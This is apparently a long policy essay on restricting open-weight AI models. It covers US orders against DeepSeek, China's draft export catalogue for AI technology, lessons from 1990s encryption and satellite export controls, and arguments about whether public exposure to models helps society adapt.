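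In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). It did not prohibit anything. The same month, Reuters found that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations, according to a later Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

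The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had meanwhile taken a firmer step against DeepSeek. Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed an order on July 24, but the department made it public only on October 19, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. Civilian agencies must remove and stop buying DeepSeek's products, as well as other companies' products developed using its technology. Private businesses and individuals may keep using them, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders, which Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes as narrower.

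Most of the department's stated reasons concern DeepSeek's hosted service. DeepSeek sends prompts and answers to servers in China, stores user data there, and offers an iPhone app in which researchers found critical vulnerabilities. None of these problems arises when an agency runs downloaded weights on its own computers. The department also warned that the models can produce inaccurate or biased content, which does apply to the weights. An order limited to the hosted service would have addressed most of the stated risk without affecting agencies that run the weights themselves.

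Federal contractors bear much of the cost. Standard contract clauses require them to make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied or used anything developed with DeepSeek, and to report it within three business days of finding it, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The inquiry is hard when a product's maker hides which model it built on, as Cursor's did with Kimi. Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception. That period apparently ended on September 22, four weeks before the notice appeared in the Federal Register, so a contractor who first read it there was too late to ask its agency to apply.

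### The House committees' recommendations

On November 20 the chairmen of the two House committees that had studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor made 12 recommendations. They want Congress or the administration to extend the DeepSeek restrictions to other Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Operators of critical infrastructure would have to remove Chinese models from sensitive functions, and nobody could buy such models with federal cybersecurity grants. Senator Tom Cotton had also urged the Commerce Secretary in a letter to ban Chinese AI for agencies and contractors, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*.

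Most private companies could still use Chinese models under these proposals. A power company could not use them for sensitive work and would have to pay to switch. The chairmen also propose a standard for identifying where a model comes from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and components inside a product. Software makers would pay to compile these lists, and their customers would no longer have to guess where the models in a product came from.

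The security benefit is less clear than the cost. The committees did not establish that any of the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that DoorDash told the committees it treats the models' outputs as untrusted, checks that model files have not been altered and accepts only secure file formats. Uren finds the committees' account of specific risks vague. The chairmen's stronger argument is about hacking. They say that in September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. But hackers could still use the model if American power companies stopped using it.

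The recommendation Uren likes best would put the cost on taxpayers and the closed developers. The chairmen propose a national programme that would give American open-weight developers public computing power, shared testing facilities, government customers and lawful access to leading American models for training. That access could require OpenAI and Anthropic to let American competitors distill their models. If the programme produced a good open model, American companies could stop using Chinese models without paying hosted prices. None of the 12 recommendations had become law by late November.

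### China's draft export catalogue

In July, China's Ministry of Commerce led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both closed and open, according to a Reuters report discussed in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. On October 16 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's catalogue of exports that are banned or need a licence. The draft would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese-language guide to the revision by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

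The Ministry of Commerce said it wanted to keep dangerous technology from non-state actors who could attack sensitive systems, a reason American supporters of restriction also give. ChinaTalk (2026) interprets the controls on leading models as mainly protecting Chinese intellectual property.

A language model could need a licence for either of two reasons. One is that its developer trained it on "important data", meaning information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The other is that it meets any one of three tests of scale or strength:

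- training took at least 10^26 computing operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

The licence requirement covers the model's weights and also its source code, its architecture and the techniques used to train it.

*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, combines the data and parameter tests, so a model of 2 trillion parameters would need a licence only if its developer had also trained it on important data. ChinaTalk and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat the tests as separate. Their reading is probably better because they analyse the Chinese text in more detail.

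On that reading, Kimi K3's core technology falls under the controls because its 2.8 trillion parameters are 40% above the limit, and meeting one test is enough. K3 is almost certainly below the threshold for computing operations, since the estimates that ChinaTalk cites put the most heavily trained Chinese models at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that threshold. K3's weights are nevertheless exempt, because Moonshot published them in July and the draft excludes technology already in the public domain. The controls would cover only what Moonshot has kept private, such as its training code. On the Bloomberg reading, whether K3's technology is covered would depend on its training data, which outsiders have not seen.

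A successor to K3 of the same size would not have that exemption before its release, so Moonshot would need a licence to publish the weights. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the ministry promises automatic licences for open-source development, which would let exports go ahead once the company registers them. The American category 4E091 had the same threshold of 10^26 operations but exempted open releases altogether.

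A model with 1 trillion parameters, roughly the size of the largest from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai, would be below both numerical limits. It could still fall under the top-ten test, which covers specialized abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency as well as overall performance. The draft doesn't name the organization whose rankings count. Chinese models took the top three places by usage on OpenRouter in October, so a cheap, popular model might need a licence without being especially powerful.

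A model with 8 billion parameters would normally be free of the controls unless it topped a specialized ranking or its developer had trained it on important data. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the data rule does not apply if the important data is legally available to the public. It also does not apply if that data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, provided that it did not substantially improve core research in its field, the developer took security precautions and the model does not reproduce it.

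Developers can avoid some of this. ChinaTalk notes that they have an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final, and could design later ones to stay just under 2 trillion parameters. Staying under 2 trillion will be harder for the largest developers. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

### What China left free

Foreign customers could still use even the largest Chinese models through an app, a website or an API. Small versions that run on a phone or laptop would also stay outside the controls. If a Chinese company put a covered model on its own servers abroad, that would count as an export but could qualify for an automatic licence.

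This arrangement favours Chinese companies that sell hosted models. A foreign customer could send its data to a Chinese provider without any Chinese licence, but the provider would need one to hand over the weights. A Chinese developer that finds licensing slow could sell hosted access instead, which could earn it more than free downloads. The burden would fall on foreign customers who need the weights because they cannot send data abroad.

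One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since October 16, Chinese companies have had to register before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad, licensing it for foreign use or coming under foreign control. The rule also covers deals already under way. The foreign-control condition makes it harder to avoid the restrictions through a foreign takeover. In December 2025 Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese regulators later had it reversed. ChinaTalk says similar deals would now need an export licence. It is unclear whether a company must register an ordinary open release, but the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases.

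The public comment period closed on November 15, according to The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). Jincheng Tongda & Neal's guide, dated two days later, still treats the catalogue as a draft, though it relies on the October texts. It warns companies not to count on the automatic licences until the ministries issue final rules. An automatic licence requires little more than paperwork from a developer, but the same system would let officials start refusing licences. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, writes that Beijing is "making clear that it can" shut off the flow.

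### Countries that build on other people's models

Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government helped to fund, was Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. The Japanese company Abeja used Alibaba's Qwen for another government-funded model, and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, also uses Qwen. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes these examples.

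American restrictions could affect such countries through trade. The DeepSeek order covers products that other companies developed with DeepSeek's technology, so an American civilian agency apparently could not buy a service that runs on Rakuten AI 3.0. American cloud companies rent out computers all over the world, so banning them from dealing with Chinese developers would have had wider effects. A start-up in Jakarta that ran Qwen on Amazon's machines might have lost access under a rule made to protect American networks. It could have moved to a Chinese or local cloud company, which Washington probably does not want.

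Chinese restrictions would affect the supply of new models, but users could keep the weights they have already downloaded. Indian companies that use DeepSeek and Qwen now face uncertainty about future releases and commercial use, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Thorbecke expects a cutoff to hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than the Chinese AI industry. If the United States also stopped its developers from publishing weights, the loss would be much greater, because users could not replace an unavailable Chinese model with an American one.

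A common reply is that such countries were never very independent. A government that holds a foreign model's weights can keep running that model, but it depends on the supplier for the next one. The House chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". In July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Homeland Security Newswire expects the organization to spread Chinese AI abroad and thinks it could also ration access to it.

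The weights also reflect their developer's choices. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. The security firm CrowdStrike found that the same model was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts mentioned topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. A government with the weights can test for such problems and try to train them away, but it needs skilled staff and may miss some.

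Downloaded weights still give a country more independence than a hosted model does. Suppose a public service worth $100 million a year runs on a foreign model, and moving it to another takes six months, the longest that DoorDash expected. If the supplier shuts off a hosted model without notice, the service stops and the country loses $50 million. If the supplier instead stops publishing new weights, the country can keep running its old copy. Even if the service steadily lost value at a rate of 25% a year as it fell behind newer models, the loss over those six months would be only about $3 million. These figures are invented, but the gap is wide enough that the weights would remain the safer choice under much less favourable assumptions.

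The weights therefore give a country time to find another supplier or train its own model. Japan and Singapore have the money and engineers to make some use of that time. A poorer country may have neither. If China and the United States both stopped publishing strong models, it would have to choose between a hosted service that a foreign government can shut off and an open model that becomes more outdated each year.

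## What earlier export controls cost

No government appears to have blocked the publication of open weights long enough for anyone to measure the cost. The United States restricted exports of two earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses, encryption software and commercial satellites, and later relaxed both controls. Officials and companies argued for years about what the controls cost, and their estimates differ widely.

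### Forty-bit keys

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key, a long number, can read it. Each extra binary digit, or bit, in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try. In the early 1990s the US government classed most encryption software as a munition, so companies needed the State Department's permission to sell it abroad. From 1992, companies could export mass-market software much more easily if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Americans could use encryption of any strength within the United States.

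The fullest account of these rules is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), by a committee of lawyers, computer scientists and former intelligence officials. The committee found that the government's main aim was to delay the spread of strong encryption so that American agencies could keep reading foreign communications. It found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

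Forty-bit keys soon proved too short. In the summer of 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to find the key to an encrypted Netscape order form in eight days. In January 1996 a student at MIT did the same with a single $83,000 computer, which could have tried all 1.1 trillion possible keys in 15 days. The same machine would have needed about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's encryption standard at the time.

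The limit also weakened software inside the United States, where it had no legal force. Netscape sold a boxed browser with strong encryption but put weak encryption in the downloadable version, because foreigners could download it too. Far more Americans used the download. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that customers could replace, but the committee expected that many never would. Writing a second version of a program costs little, but marketing and supporting it for years costs much more, so companies tended to sell the weaker version everywhere.

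Some developers removed features that the rules probably allowed. The government permitted strong encryption for checking the identity of a computer's users, which is what the program Kerberos does. But Kerberos could also encrypt messages, so most sites that distributed it removed all the encryption code, including the part that checked identities. As far as the committee knew, nobody had asked for a formal ruling on a version without the message feature. Small firms without export lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether.

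### Estimates of lost sales

The software and computer industries put several figures on their losses:

| Who published the estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association | $160 million | Known losses in 1993 |
| Business Software Alliance | $6–9 billion | American revenue "at risk" in 1993 |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | $3–6 billion | Possible loss of encryption sales in 2000 |
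| Computer Systems Policy Project | $30–60 billion | Possible loss of related computer sales in 2000 |

The largest figure is 375 times the smallest, mainly because the estimates count different things. The first covers losses that companies could name. The last covers whole computer systems that foreigners might decline to buy because the encryption was weak. *Confronting a Crisis*, in the magazine Reason, reported that the controls could cost encryption manufacturers "as much as $60 billion in lost sales", apparently applying to them the top of the range for all computer systems.

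The National Research Council committee could not determine the size of the affected market "to within a factor of more than 100". Its lowest estimate was a few hundred million dollars a year, which it considered significant but not enough to decide the policy. National security officials thought the industry's claims were much too high.

Lost sales are hard to count because most leave no record. A foreign bank that never invites an American company to bid may be avoiding export paperwork, or may think American products are too expensive. It is also unclear whether to count the full price of a lost sale or only the part attributable to encryption. Few people buy a word processor for its encryption, but a customer who insists on strong encryption will reject the whole program.

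Even an accurate sales figure would overstate the loss to the country. Engineers who cannot sell one product usually make something else, so the economic cost is only the extra value that the lost trade would have created. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* says this cost is usually a fraction of the lost sales, and estimates it at between $500 million and $14 billion for the whole American export control system in recent years. Claims about the business that America would lose by restricting open weights need the same correction.

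All the industry estimates also leave out losses to users, which are not counted as lost software sales. The committee heard of a break-in at a multinational company's customer support office in China, where the intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but export rules had hampered the company's efforts to install it because a Chinese firm owned the site.

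### Foreign encryption products

Critics of the controls argued that foreigners could easily buy encryption elsewhere. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues counted 805 products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in 29 countries eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used methods stronger than the American 56-bit standard. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey.

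A count of products doesn't measure how many people used them or how well they worked. When the National Research Council committee read the brochures and manuals for some foreign products in 1996, it found a British one that accepted a key of a single character. The committee had no reason to think comparable American products were any better, and Hoffman and colleagues also judged foreign and American products about equal on average.

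The larger difference was in general-purpose software. Very few foreign companies built encryption into it, and the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) found none that did. Most people use encryption only when it comes with something they already have. The committee therefore concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad, though it noted that few Americans used encryption either. The controls did not stop major foreign powers from using encryption, because they built their own systems.

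By 1996 American companies were losing parts of the world market. Hoffman and colleagues quote what government advisers reported in 1998 about Brokat, a German company that started by selling German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Within about four years it had half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most 10% of its revenue, so the export controls on encryption had also cost American firms sales of banking software. Brokat is one conspicuous success, and the advisers do not say how many similar firms failed.

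### Relaxation in 2000

The government loosened the rules in stages. From 1996 it allowed companies to export encryption of any strength if someone could recover the keys, and ordinary 56-bit products for a two-year transition period. The recovery policy created a new commercial problem because foreign governments and competitors told customers that American products contained a back door for the US government. By 1999 the government faced bills in Congress and lawsuits challenging the controls under the First Amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

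The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* largely ended the controls on January 14, 2000. Companies could now sell encryption of any key length to almost any private customer abroad, usually after a technical review. Most sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, and embargoes on countries such as Iran and North Korea stayed in place. A programmer who published open-source encryption code only had to give the bureau the code's internet address, and did not have to check who downloaded it. The 2025 rule on model weights, category 4E091, was similarly lenient toward published files.

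### The weak keys that stayed behind

Some of the damage became clear only 15 years later. To comply with the old limits, programmers had built a weaker "export-grade" mode into the software that secures web traffic, so that American servers could communicate with foreign browsers. Many servers still accepted that mode long after the law had stopped requiring it.

In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection, for example on a shared wireless network, could make a vulnerable browser and server fall back on the export-grade mode and then break the weak key. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that breaking one such key cost researchers about $100. They chose the key used by the website of the NSA, which had helped enforce the limits in the 1990s. Servers usually kept the same weak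 key until someone restarted them, so breaking one key could expose many visitors.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), at the University of Michigan, scanned the internet to see how many servers still accepted the old mode:

| Servers offering secure connections | March 3, 2015 | Later in March |
|---|---|---|
| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| Among the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% |

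Administrators fixed most of the vulnerable trusted servers within weeks of learning about the weakness, though the most popular sites improved much less. Sites still accepting export-grade keys on March 10 included those of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Later that year researchers found a related flaw, Logjam, in another method of agreeing on encryption keys. They estimated that 8.4% of the million most popular sites were vulnerable. Most vulnerable servers used the same published numbers, so after a week of preparatory computing an attacker could break each connection to them in about a minute.

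FREAK depended on browser bugs as well as the export controls, and administrators could have switched off the old mode at any time after 2000. The researchers measured how many servers were open to attack, not how many attackers took advantage, so their figures cannot be converted into a sum of money. None of the 1990s estimates included this loss of security.

### Commercial satellites as munitions

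While the government was relaxing the export rules for encryption, Congress tightened the rules for satellites. In 1998, after allegations that American satellite makers had helped China improve its rockets, it passed a law that moved commercial satellites and their parts to the State Department's munitions list starting in 1999. The law also removed the president's power to move them back, which he kept for every other civilian technology with military uses.

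The change mattered because the two departments handled licences differently. According to the National Research Council, in the mid-1990s the Commerce Department had to decide on a licence within 120 days and consider whether foreigners could buy an equivalent elsewhere. The State Department had no deadline, could ignore foreign supply, and did not have to defend its refusals in court.

The American share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). The assessment, which used data from a Commerce Department survey, attributed to export controls an average of $588 million a year in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006.

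The Commerce Department then ran a larger survey, which companies were legally required to answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) covers 3,780 companies, universities and other organizations. Of the 995 that used the export control system for space products, 35% said the rules had cost them sales to foreign competitors between 2009 and 2012. The bureau added up their reported ranges to get a total of $988 million to $2 billion, or roughly $250 million to $500 million a year. Most of the affected organizations reported losing less than $2 million each over the four years, while two reported losing more than $100 million each.

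Respondents also described how they lost the business. Foreign customers didn't want to wait up to six months for a licence, and some told American suppliers to leave controlled parts out of their bids. European companies asked local firms to design equivalents of American parts, then advertised satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning free of parts controlled under the US munitions regulations (ITAR). 128 organizations said the rules had helped to create foreign competitors.

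Like the makers of Kerberos, many companies gave up more than the law required. One large company refused to sell magnets to a Canadian satellite supplier because it found the rules too hard to decipher, even though the customer said the parts were uncontrolled. The rules also affected universities, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign student can count as an export. Among universities that used the system, 28% changed their research spending because of the rules, compared with 9% of companies.

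These are the respondents' own estimates, and a company that loses a contract has reason to blame the government. The bureau also had an interest in the findings, because the administration was planning to move many satellite licences to it from the State Department.

### How much of the fall had other causes

The studies don't estimate how much of the 22-point fall in market share the controls caused. Slides by Nelson, an analyst at the bureau, list export controls, foreign competition and variable demand among the problems of larger space companies. Foreign competition is hard to treat as a separate cause, because the controls encouraged some of it. Europe and Japan would probably have improved their satellites anyway, though perhaps more slowly.

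Suppose, for illustration, that the world's satellite makers earned $8 billion a year in the early 2000s. The 22-point fall would then be worth $1.76 billion a year. The $588 million that the 2007 study attributed to the controls would account for about a third of that, leaving two-thirds to other causes.

The industry's own estimate is much higher. In SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012), the Aerospace Industries Association says that American manufacturers lost $21 billion in satellite revenue between 1999 and 2009. That is about $1.9 billion a year, more than the entire fall. If that were right, foreign companies would have gained nothing from their own improvements, which is hard to believe. A third is the better guess, but it depends on the assumed size of the market and on companies' judgement of why they lost sales.

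Undoing the law took 15 years. The defence act for fiscal year 2010 ordered the Pentagon to assess a change, and the Pentagon published its assessment in 2012. Congress restored the president's authority in early 2013, and in 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites and parts to the Commerce Department's list. Sixteen critical technologies stayed on the munitions list. By 2016 the new rules allowed companies to export more commercial space products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Industry Launches a New Phase* (2016), but the "ITAR-free" competitors were already in business.

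### What carries over to model weights

The satellite and encryption controls both gave foreign suppliers a selling point. Foreign suppliers already lead in open weights, so American companies would have less market share to lose from a ban on publishing weights than American satellite makers did under the satellite law. The encryption controls slowed foreign use mainly because American companies dominated everyday software, and they do not dominate open models.

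The way lawful companies responded to earlier controls probably applies best to open models. Kerberos distributors and the magnet maker were much more cautious than the rules required because they could be penalized for a mistake but not for turning down a sale. In the survey, 118 of the 514 organizations that reported some harm from the controls did not use the export system for space products, and the bureau thought bad experiences had driven some of them away. A federal contractor that has to certify that it doesn't use DeepSeek may likewise decide to avoid every Chinese model. A restriction can therefore cut off more lawful users than its terms cover.

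The slow reversal of earlier export controls is only partly a guide to restrictions on model weights. The export-grade mode was still on the web 15 years after the government lifted the limit. The satellite rules lasted so long partly because Congress had written them into law, but category 4E091 was only an agency rule, and the Commerce Department dropped it four months after issuing it. If a restriction on weights did last, companies might leave old models running in their products for years after newer ones became available, as administrators did with export-grade keys.

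### Where weights differ

Encryption mainly protects its users. Criminals and hostile armies can hide behind it, but it doesn't break into anyone's computer, so the committee could recommend that the government promote its use while keeping some export controls. A capable model can find flaws that a defender can repair or an attacker can exploit. FREAK and Logjam are good evidence of what happens when a rule weakens a defensive tool, and that evidence applies to defensive uses of models, such as Hugging Face's investigation of its July break-in. They don't help estimate the harm from attacks that a restriction on weights might prevent. Preventing that harm could be worth far more than the intelligence that the encryption controls preserved. Governments keep the value of that intelligence secret, so the encryption case provides no measure of benefits to set against the costs.

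Satellites are a poor guide to enforcing controls on weights, because an official can stop a satellite at a port or refuse to let it travel to a launch site. Foreign customers got round the American rules by buying from other suppliers. Weights behave like software, which the committee described as "infinitely reproducible at low cost and with perfect fidelity". A ban on weights would therefore have to stop the first release, whereas the satellite controls could keep a particular American design out of China for years.

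Encryption also has far more producers than leading AI models do. Hoffman and colleagues found 512 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products, and a single skilled programmer can write such software from published descriptions. Only a few companies can pay for the computing power to train a leading AI model, and most of them are American or Chinese. If China's draft export controls led to actual refusals and the United States also banned publication, the two governments could stop most new releases of the strongest weights. No two governments could have done the same to encryption. A joint restriction on weights would therefore be more effective against misusers than the encryption controls were, but it would also do more harm to lawful users.

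## The argument that diffusion teaches the public to protect itself

Some opponents of restriction say that it also weakens the public's defences. People and institutions learn to cope with a technology by living with it, they argue, so a government that keeps a capability from the public leaves everyone less prepared when it arrives anyway. The argument is much stronger for threats like phone fraud, where a company can learn a good deal from repeated attempts, than for a man-made virus, which might do catastrophic harm before anyone could adapt.

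### What adaptation means

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they have spread. The paper borrows from climate policy, which distinguishes cutting emissions to limit warming from building sea walls to limit the damage warming causes. Restricting weights is like cutting emissions, because it aims to limit the spread of capabilities.

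Their running example is a criminal who uses a language model to write fraudulent emails to a company's staff. The company can take several measures that work no matter who controls the model. It can make names and contact details harder to find, train staff to recognize such emails, and let only a few people open its most sensitive files. It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that a stolen archive is less useful to a buyer.

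Some adaptation happens without planning. Fewer pedestrians die on British roads than in the past partly because people take more care, but speed limits and safety campaigns also helped. Adaptation can also be slow, as it was with smoking, where governments took decades to act after most people understood the harm.

Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation would make the open release of models safer. Someone could accept this and still reject the claim that open release produces adaptation.

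### Education and protective incentives

Using models could help the public adapt by teaching people what the models can do and how they fail. A student who has caught a chatbot inventing a book is more likely to check the next reference it gives her. A man who has cloned his own voice on a laptop has good reason to doubt an urgent call for money in a relative's voice.

Most of this education doesn't require open weights, since hosted chatbots also cite books that don't exist. Open weights also let people see what hosted providers try to block, such as how convincingly a model can imitate a particular person, and let researchers examine why a model fails. Restricting weights removes only these extra lessons, which may matter a lot to a security researcher but very little to the student.

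Exposure could also give people a reason to pay for defence once a threat is visible and widespread. Suppose a company loses $200,000 a month to callers who imitate its executives. It will gladly pay $20,000 a month for staff to ring back before making large transfers. Before the losses began, it would have been spending that money on a danger it had only read about. An insurer that has handled a few hundred such claims can set a price for cover and refuse firms that don't ring back. Legislators start to hear from voters who have lost money.

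Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of predictions of sudden AI catastrophe, make a similar point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Kapoor also led the 2024 paper on marginal risk. The two note a long-standing complaint that governments spend far too little on dangers such as pandemics, and write that if worry about AI misuse made that spending more urgent, "that would be a good outcome."

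They also explain why such incentives sometimes fail. People can usually trace a transport accident to a faulty product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Harm from social media is much harder to trace, researchers still dispute the evidence, and regulators have been slow to act. AI misuse includes cases of both kinds. A company knows when it has paid a false invoice, but a town may never learn that a foreign government wrote half the comments on its local news site.

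### The premises

As an argument against restricting weights, the case needs four premises:

1. The capability will reach the public sooner or later, whatever one government does.
2. A restriction delays the public's exposure to it.
3. Exposure produces learning faster than it produces harm.
4. What people learn from weak models helps them against stronger ones.

If the first premise were false, a government could keep the capability from the public permanently, and nobody would need to adapt to it. If any of the other premises is false, the restriction may not leave the public less protected.

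### How quickly a capability spreads

The evidence for the first premise is good. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how the cost of training has fallen. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better methods halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together those rates cut the cost by more than 90% in two years. That fits a claim by the company Mosaic that in 2022 it could match OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, for a tenth of the price.

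In their analysis, cheaper training lets more people afford a model of any given strength and lets the biggest spenders afford a stronger one than before. Leading companies therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, and others reproduce them later, even if nobody publishes any weights.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments can regulate the world's most advanced models by focusing on a few companies with enormous computing clusters. Restricting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, means covering more people every year as the ability gets cheaper. She compares such restrictions to nuclear controls in a world where a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot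 of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, object when researchers defend a risky publication by saying that another group would soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, the capability spreads because they all expect it to. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask instead what decision they would like the whole field to make.

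This is good advice for a profession, but it is harder for a single government to follow, since the US government cannot make Alibaba's decisions. The question would suit a joint American and Chinese restriction much better.

### What a restriction delays

The first two premises are in tension. If an equally good Chinese model is already available, an American ban on publishing weights barely delays anyone's exposure, so the public misses little learning. The argument from adaptation is strongest against a restriction that works for a year or two and then stops working.

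A delay also gives people time to prepare before they are exposed. Toner calls the gap between a capability's arrival in the leading models and its general availability an "adaptation buffer". During that gap, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She suggests using it, for example, to train the operators of power and water systems, build the newest models' abilities into security software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

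Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying general availability with limited measures, and Toner values the existing lag between closed and open models for this reason. They can also start the buffer earlier by forecasting better. Toner argued that the buffer for models' ability to help novices make known pathogens had already begun, because company tests showed that this ability was coming.

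The buffers may be short. Toner thought in 2025 that a task requiring a world-class computing cluster could often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Kapoor and Narayanan's later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, puts the gap between the leading models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. The House chairmen's comparison of Z.ai's newest model with Anthropic's Mythos Preview implies a gap of roughly five months.

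Supporters of diffusion can reply that people rarely prepare for what they haven't experienced. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to prepare, but they acknowledge why governments don't. Preparation requires legislators to pass laws and find money, agencies to cooperate, and somebody to get help to thousands of schools, hospitals and small utilities, whereas a president can restrict an AI company with one order. Restriction is therefore tempting even where preparation would work better, and a government that has announced a ban may feel it has dealt with the problem.

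Preparation also depends on what developers disclose. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), a theoretical economics paper, points out that the scientists and companies best placed to foresee harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop a technology, so they have little reason to report their beliefs truthfully. A developer may play down a danger if it expects a warning to delay its own product, and a company that sells hosted models may exaggerate the danger of a rival's open ones.

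These replies show that a delay can easily be wasted, but not that exposing the public is the only way to prepare it.

### Whether learning outruns harm

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which Shevlane and Dafoe have examined most carefully. They wrote after OpenAI decided in February 2019 to withhold the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. Critics cited a principle from computer security, that publishing a weakness helps people fix it. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile.

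Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether the principle carries over from software to AI. On the attackers' side, they consider whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication helps people in a middle range of skill most, because experts could work it out for themselves and complete beginners can't apply it. Published weights extend this range to people who couldn't afford to train a model. On the defenders' side, what matters is whether a fix exists and how hard it is to spread:

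| Weakness | Fix | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a program | A patch, often within weeks | The software maker, through automatic updates |
| Master-key locks that a tenant's key can defeat | Replace the lock system | Every building owner |
| Trust in a familiar voice on the phone | Check identity another way | Almost everybody |
| A virus with no vaccine | None yet | Nobody can |

AI imitates people, so many of its misuses exploit ordinary social habits like the one in the third row. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They wrote before models could find software flaws by themselves. Because models now can, much of the danger falls in the first row, where defence is easiest.

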